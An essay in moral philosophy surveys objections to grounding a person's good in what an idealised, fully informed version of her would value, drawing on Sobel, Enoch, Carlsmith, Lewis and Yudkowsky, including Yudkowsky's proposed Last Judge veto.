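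Connie Rosati, writing a year after Sobel, added that what a person learns from an experience depends on their character. A shy person and a bold one could both spend a year on the stage and learn very different things about acting. To know how every life feels to the people it suits, the judge would need traits that exclude each other. Rosati doubted that one person could have them all, or that such a person would have any authority over the original. To know so much, the judge has had to become very different from the woman, who might therefore not care what the judge thinks.

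Brandt's patient has to picture the relevant information vividly, but Velleman objected that the same information can affect people differently depending on its presentation. A table of deaths from bee stings, a photograph of one swollen face and a story about a brave aunt could all be accurate and still leave the forager with three different attitudes to climbing for honey. There may be no ideal presentation, in which case "fully informed" describes several possible versions of her who want different things.

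These objections are strongest against theories that need a judge to rank every possible life. To find out whether enjoyment is worth anything, the judge only has to enjoy something and compare that with not enjoying it, which she can do without ever having been Amish. If anything, the objections support the woman with the honey, because they give her a reason to distrust a judge whose taste may have been dulled by so much experience.

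Asarnow's *Review of David Sobel, From Valuing to Value* describes Sobel as both a critic and a stalwart defender of subjectivism, the family of theories on which a person's good depends on her own attitudes.

### A watch that makes the time

David Enoch's objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005) would apply even if full information were easy to get. If you want to know the time, you have a reason to make sure your watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a weak battery could make it wrong. But if your watch *determined* the time, whatever it showed would be correct, so you would have no such reason to make sure the battery was good.

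Enoch thinks subjectivists are in the second position. They say that the woman's attitudes make things valuable for her, so he asks why they don't use the attitudes she actually has. Correcting her ignorance first would make sense if she were trying to detect a value that existed independently of her, but subjectivists deny that there is any such value. Idealising often gives more plausible results, but Enoch finds it ad hoc to justify the correction that way, since that gives no reason for it within the theory.

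Sobel replied in 2009 that subjectivists do have a reason to idealise. He argued that when people want something, they want the thing itself, so someone who misunderstands an option has an attitude to something else. If the woman wants a honeycomb because she expects honey, and it holds only wax, her desire was for honey. Learning more about her options makes her attitudes more truly about them. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. In its abstract, he observes that philosophers who explain value by our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses instead of counting them all.

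Sobel's reply seems right about the honeycomb, but it doesn't justify everything that many extrapolations include. It supports giving the woman information about honey, but not obviously making her calmer, more consistent or more the person she wished she were, because none of these changes need improve her grasp of what honey is like. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, similarly complains that both critics and defenders overlook how different the roles of idealisation can be. He thinks subjectivism requires some idealisation of people's attitudes, though not the kind most subjectivists propose.

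If Sobel is right, the authority of the idealised self depends on why she changed her mind. If the idealised self stopped valuing honey because she discovered that she had really loved the climb, she now understands her own enjoyment better, and the woman should listen to her. If she stopped because she spent a century among people who mocked sweet things, she has learned nothing about honey that would give the woman a reason to follow her.

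### Mirrors or puppies

Carlsmith takes this worry much further in an essay on the limits of idealised values. There he criticises a view he was once inclined to hold, that a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value.

He begins with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its programmers wrote this goal in one place in its code, so they can make Clippy cleverer and better informed and then check that the goal is still there. But they don't need to idealise Clippy to find out what it values, because they can already read that in the code. Humans have no such separate record of their values. Their desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and the theory relies on idealisation to produce a set of values from them, so there is nothing to check the result against.

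Carlsmith next imagines that a fully informed version of himself might need a brain the size of a galaxy. This "Galaxy Joe" shows him its favourite world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines, computing something ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

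Carlsmith could create this world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see for himself what is good about the puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculously serious mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced Galaxy Joe, but that doesn't tell him whether the process would show him something precious or turn him into an alien.

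Less exotic cases raise the same doubt as a galaxy-sized brain that replaces pleasure with something incomprehensible. Carlsmith describes a novel that turns its readers into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist who learns that it would make her an egoist too has to decide whether reading it belongs in her idealisation. In another example, people who spend time in an experience machine come to regard its bliss as the highest good. Someone who now cares more about other things could see the machine as addictive, or as showing her how good pleasure is. So an idealised self might value pleasure too much or too little, and people could reasonably distrust either result.

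Settling such cases requires choosing how to idealise a person, and Carlsmith considers three ways to make that choice. The first is to find a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks, such as giving her full information. But if no fact establishes what a person should want for its own sake, she won't find out by learning all the facts. It is also strange to give a fully informed version of an ant much authority over the ant, and it is unclear why a human's vastly more intelligent successor should have more authority over the human.

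The second is to use the procedure that the person already favours. But she may be torn between several, and her opinions about them are just more of her attitudes. If her preferred method of reflection would make her give up something she loves, she might sensibly give up the method instead. The third is to use whatever procedure her idealised self would favour. That is circular and too easy to satisfy. If someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she might favour the brainwashing, believing it had improved her judgement.

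Asking for more checks doesn't solve her problem either. Suppose ten copies of her think for a thousand years, and ten more copies approve each step. She would have no clear reason to choose those numbers over a hundred copies or a billion years. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

He also shows what happens to a person who only ever defers. Suppose that "good" means "what I would believe to be good if I were fully informed", and that someone is now fully informed. She asks whether pleasure is good. It is good if she would believe so with full information, and she has full information, so does she believe it? That depends on whether it is good. She can go round like this for ever, because she has no grounds for an opinion except her own opinion. (As Carlsmith says, a theory that appeals to desires avoids this particular loop, since a desire can arise without her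 deciding what is good.)

Carlsmith concludes that people can't simply defer to their idealised selves. What they would value after some idealisation process is a fact about them, and they still have to decide how to respond to it. He describes a friend who was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject this self even if every reasonable process leads to it.

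He still thinks idealised selves can be good advisers. He imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, and he would take its warnings seriously. If it built a civilisation of ghosts, he would trust its early opinions more than those it reached after becoming incomprehensible to him. He also allows that many possible idealised selves might agree about some things. If hardly any of them wanted to spend a life eating bricks, doing that would be a mistake for him, even if they disagreed about much else.

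The difficulty with this conclusion is that it seems we can choose freely and still choose wrongly. If the friend rejects Voldemort because Voldemort is cruel, he is relying on a standard, and we can ask why that standard should take priority. If he relies on no standard, his choice looks arbitrary. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out answer. This matters less for pleasure than it might, because the woman with the honey has three things to base her choice on. She enjoys the honey, she wants to go on enjoying it, and she knows her idealised self's opinion. But she can't assume that any of these automatically outranks the others.

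### Asking for advice

Theorists have ways to keep the idealised self closer to the original person. Railton, for example, treats the idealised self as an adviser, who can recommend honey to the actual woman even if the adviser no longer likes it herself.

This prevents one kind of drift, in which a change in the adviser's tastes passes directly to the forager. It also lets the adviser correct her, for example by telling her that one nest is empty or that smoke calms bees, so she can get more of what she already wants.

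The protection fails if the adviser has changed her mind about what is good for the forager. An adviser who thinks all enjoyment worthless will presumably tell her to do something else with her afternoons. Sobel noticed a worse possibility. Many people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage, and an idealised self might see an ordinary human life much the same way. She could then advise the forager to end her life.

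We could tell the adviser to serve only the forager's current aims. She would then recommend honey whatever she thought of it, but she could never advise the forager to start caring about the stranger, except as a means to one of those aims. Under the same restriction, an adviser who had found that we were wrong to ignore some animal's suffering could not tell us so unless we already cared about it or had an aim that implied we should.

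A middle course lets the adviser appeal to anything the forager *would* care about after reflection. The adviser can then correct the forager again, but this depends on deciding which reflection counts, and the adviser was supposed to help with that decision.

### Keeping the word fixed

Someone who fears a change in her values might instead fix the meaning of "valuable", so that the word works like a name rather than a description. If Tenzing Norgay had reached the summit of Everest before Edmund Hillary, "the first person to climb Everest" would have described Tenzing, but "Edmund Hillary" would still have named Hillary. Philosophers call a term like "Edmund Hillary" rigid because it picks out the same thing in every possible situation we use it to discuss.

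On the rigid reading, our actual standards fix what we mean by "valuable", even when we talk about situations where our standards would be different. We can therefore truly say that joy would still be good if a drug made everyone despise it, because the drugged people's opinions wouldn't change what we mean by "good".

David Lewis discusses this move in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. To value a thing, for Lewis, is to *desire to desire* it, so someone can want honey and enjoy it but not value it, because she wishes she didn't want it. His theory seems to make value depend on an accident of psychology, since we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. On the rigid reading, which ties "good" to our actual dispositions, they still wouldn't have been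 good. Lewis thinks this makes the worry harder to express but doesn't remove it, since our counterparts could tie their word to their own dispositions and say that seasickness is good.

Yudkowsky makes a similar proposal in his 2008 essay *The Meaning of Right*. He asks us to imagine a brain that automatically sorts groups of objects by the remainder after division by five, so it would group 17 stones with 2 stones. No stone has a remainder attached to it, but dividing 17 by 5 still leaves 2. He thinks rightness is like this, except that the calculation is enormous and includes whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives and whether justice was done.

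A pill that makes someone want to kill doesn't change the result of this calculation, and neither does greed. If three people find a pie and one insists on having all of it, a fair division is still a third each.

On this view, asking why happiness is good is a bit like asking why 4 equals 4. Happiness is one of the criteria in the calculation, so the answer is too immediate to feel like an explanation. This may not protect the value of pleasure against every extrapolation, because the calculation also includes the arguments that would sway him if he heard them, and he treats his present values as an approximation to what he would think after hearing them all. If one of those arguments showed that happiness was worthless, then by his own standard it would never have been good.

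So there are two rigid readings, and they protect different things:

- If present opinions fix the standard, no later change of mind can make pleasure worthless. But no later change of mind can be a correction either.
- If the standard includes what present people would accept after hearing good arguments, they can be wrong now and learn better. But pleasure is then only as safe as those arguments leave it, and someone has to separate good arguments from mere mind-changing, like the novel that produces egoists.

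Yudkowsky needs the second reading because he wants to say that slave-owning societies made a moral error. If their opinions at the time had set their moral standard, they would have made no error by that standard, and their descendants who freed the slaves would have adopted a different standard, not corrected a mistake.

On the first reading, the forager is right by her standard when she says that the stranger's enjoyment isn't good, and we are right by ours when we say that it is. We can add that it was already good in her day, although she didn't think so, and she could speak about us in the same way. We aren't contradicting each other, because she and we use the word "good" for different standards. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, quotes Street's view that if another community uses "good" for a different property, no standard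 independent of both communities' attitudes determines whose sense is better.

The second reading might make the two standards agree. If the forager would come to care about the stranger after hearing the arguments that moved us, she was already wrong about him by her own standard. *The Meaning of Right* offers our shared psychology as a reason to hope for this, at least among humans. It is reasonable to hope that she would agree with us about her own enjoyment, since her capacity for liking is much the same as ours. The hope is weaker for the stranger's enjoyment, because an argument would have to build on some existing concern for him, and she may have had none.

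### Small steps

A third way to protect the original person is to idealise her in small steps. The forager first decides whether to accept a small improvement, such as learning about the stranger's band. The slightly wiser woman then decides on the next one, and so on. One of Carlsmith's readers suggested this, and Carlsmith thought it a reasonable way to imagine idealisation. The self before each step has to approve it, because the self after it may approve of almost anything, as the brainwashed lover of paperclips does.

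This would prevent sudden drift. The forager wouldn't agree to take a pill that made her hate honey, and the altruist who knew what the novel would do could refuse to read it. But even if the person at each stage accepts the next change, the series may end somewhere the first person would have hated.

As an invented example, suppose the woman gives her own enjoyment a weight of 1, and each step reduces that weight by 1 percent, which seems too little to object to. After 69 steps the weight is about 0.5, and after 300 it is about 0.05, even though nobody along the way agreed to stop valuing pleasure.

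She could prevent this by giving her original self a veto over the total change. Suppose her original self won't allow any weight to move more than 0.1 from where it started. Her weight for enjoyment then stops falling after ten steps, at about 0.90. But if her weight for concern for strangers starts at 0.1 and would otherwise rise by 0.01 with each step until it reached 1, the veto stops that after ten steps too, at 0.2. The veto blocks improvements as well as losses because it depends only on how far each weight has moved.

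| | Start | After 10 steps | After 90 steps without a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of her own enjoyment | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Weight of strangers' enjoyment | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

It would be better for her to judge the reasons for each change. Rosati later argued, similarly, that if we appeal to what a person would care about under special conditions, the person should care about the results of those conditions when thinking clearly in ordinary life. The forager might care what she would think after meeting the stranger, but not what she would think after a century of mockery.

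That lets her judge from her own standpoint, but it also makes her limits matter. If she regards the stranger's people as dangerous liars, she may refuse to meet them, and the meeting might have been the only thing that could change her mind. The same could be true of us. Carlsmith describes people whose own preferred way of reflecting would shut out further evidence very early and leave them permanently deceived. If we appeal to what they would want if they knew better, we are no longer waiting for their approval.

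Small steps help most near the start, when a person is tired, frightened or missing an obvious fact, and almost any better-informed version of her would be an improvement. Carlsmith's reader expected small steps to help much less once those problems were fixed, because it is then hard to tell which further changes are improvements.

### A visitor from 1800

How much weight should the original person's horror at their idealised self's values carry? Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. Other people would be appalled that federal law had forced every state to accept that black people are people. Even most abolitionists would be disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. The dancers on MTV would probably shock Americans from 1800 too.

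He asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. If people in 1800 had held one, they might have prevented much of what we now regard as moral progress. Yudkowsky is sure that something about a good future would horrify us too, because things will get better. This is a fair warning against trusting disgust, but it doesn't support any particular change that disgusts us, because many terrible futures would also have horrified people in 1800.

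As a safeguard for an AI acting on extrapolated wishes, he proposed a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge could veto the outcome but not adjust its details, because anyone who could adjust them would be personally deciding humanity's future. He wasn't certain that such a judge would be necessary.

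Another of his examples shows how a Last Judge could go wrong. He imagines programmers from al-Qaeda who sincerely fear making a moral mistake. We would want to advise them not to rely on their present judgement. He would also tell them to put safeguards around any Last Judge, because if they found out that everyone ends up an atheist, they would be tempted to interfere. A judge who shared their convictions could veto the correction that the procedure was meant to allow.

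If the forager were the Last Judge of our world, she might be pleased with the amount of honey but shocked by people who send money to strangers and seldom visit their mothers. If we were the Last Judge of a world in which nobody enjoyed anything or thought that this mattered, most of us would reject it. Would we be making the same mistake as the visitor from 1800?

One difference is that the visitor who is disgusted by a mixed marriage can meet the couple. We can point out that they both agreed to marry, hurt nobody and are happy together. *The Meaning of Right* answers this kind of disgust with much the same argument about consent and harm. The visitor may not be persuaded, but the argument appeals to things he already counts as good in other marriages. Much of our case for later values likewise depends on showing an earlier person that the people living under them are doing well in ways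 he can recognise.

Defenders of a world without enjoyment couldn't use the part of this argument that appeals to happiness. They could say that nobody there is in pain, or that its inhabitants know a great deal and treat each other justly, and this might persuade someone who cared mainly about those things. Someone who asked what had replaced joy would need a different reason, which might be one that no present human could follow. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world over to wishes he didn't understand, but only if he understood the reason for doing so. Without such a reason, he says, it is hard to remember why he cares.

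He thinks the original person's judgement should carry even more weight between friends. A helpful person should act on a guess about what a friend would want only as far as the friend would readily agree, because we are bad at guessing and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's view should decide what we do. So if the woman has listened to everything her idealised self can tell her and still wants the honey, we should let her have it, even if we suspect her idealised self is right.
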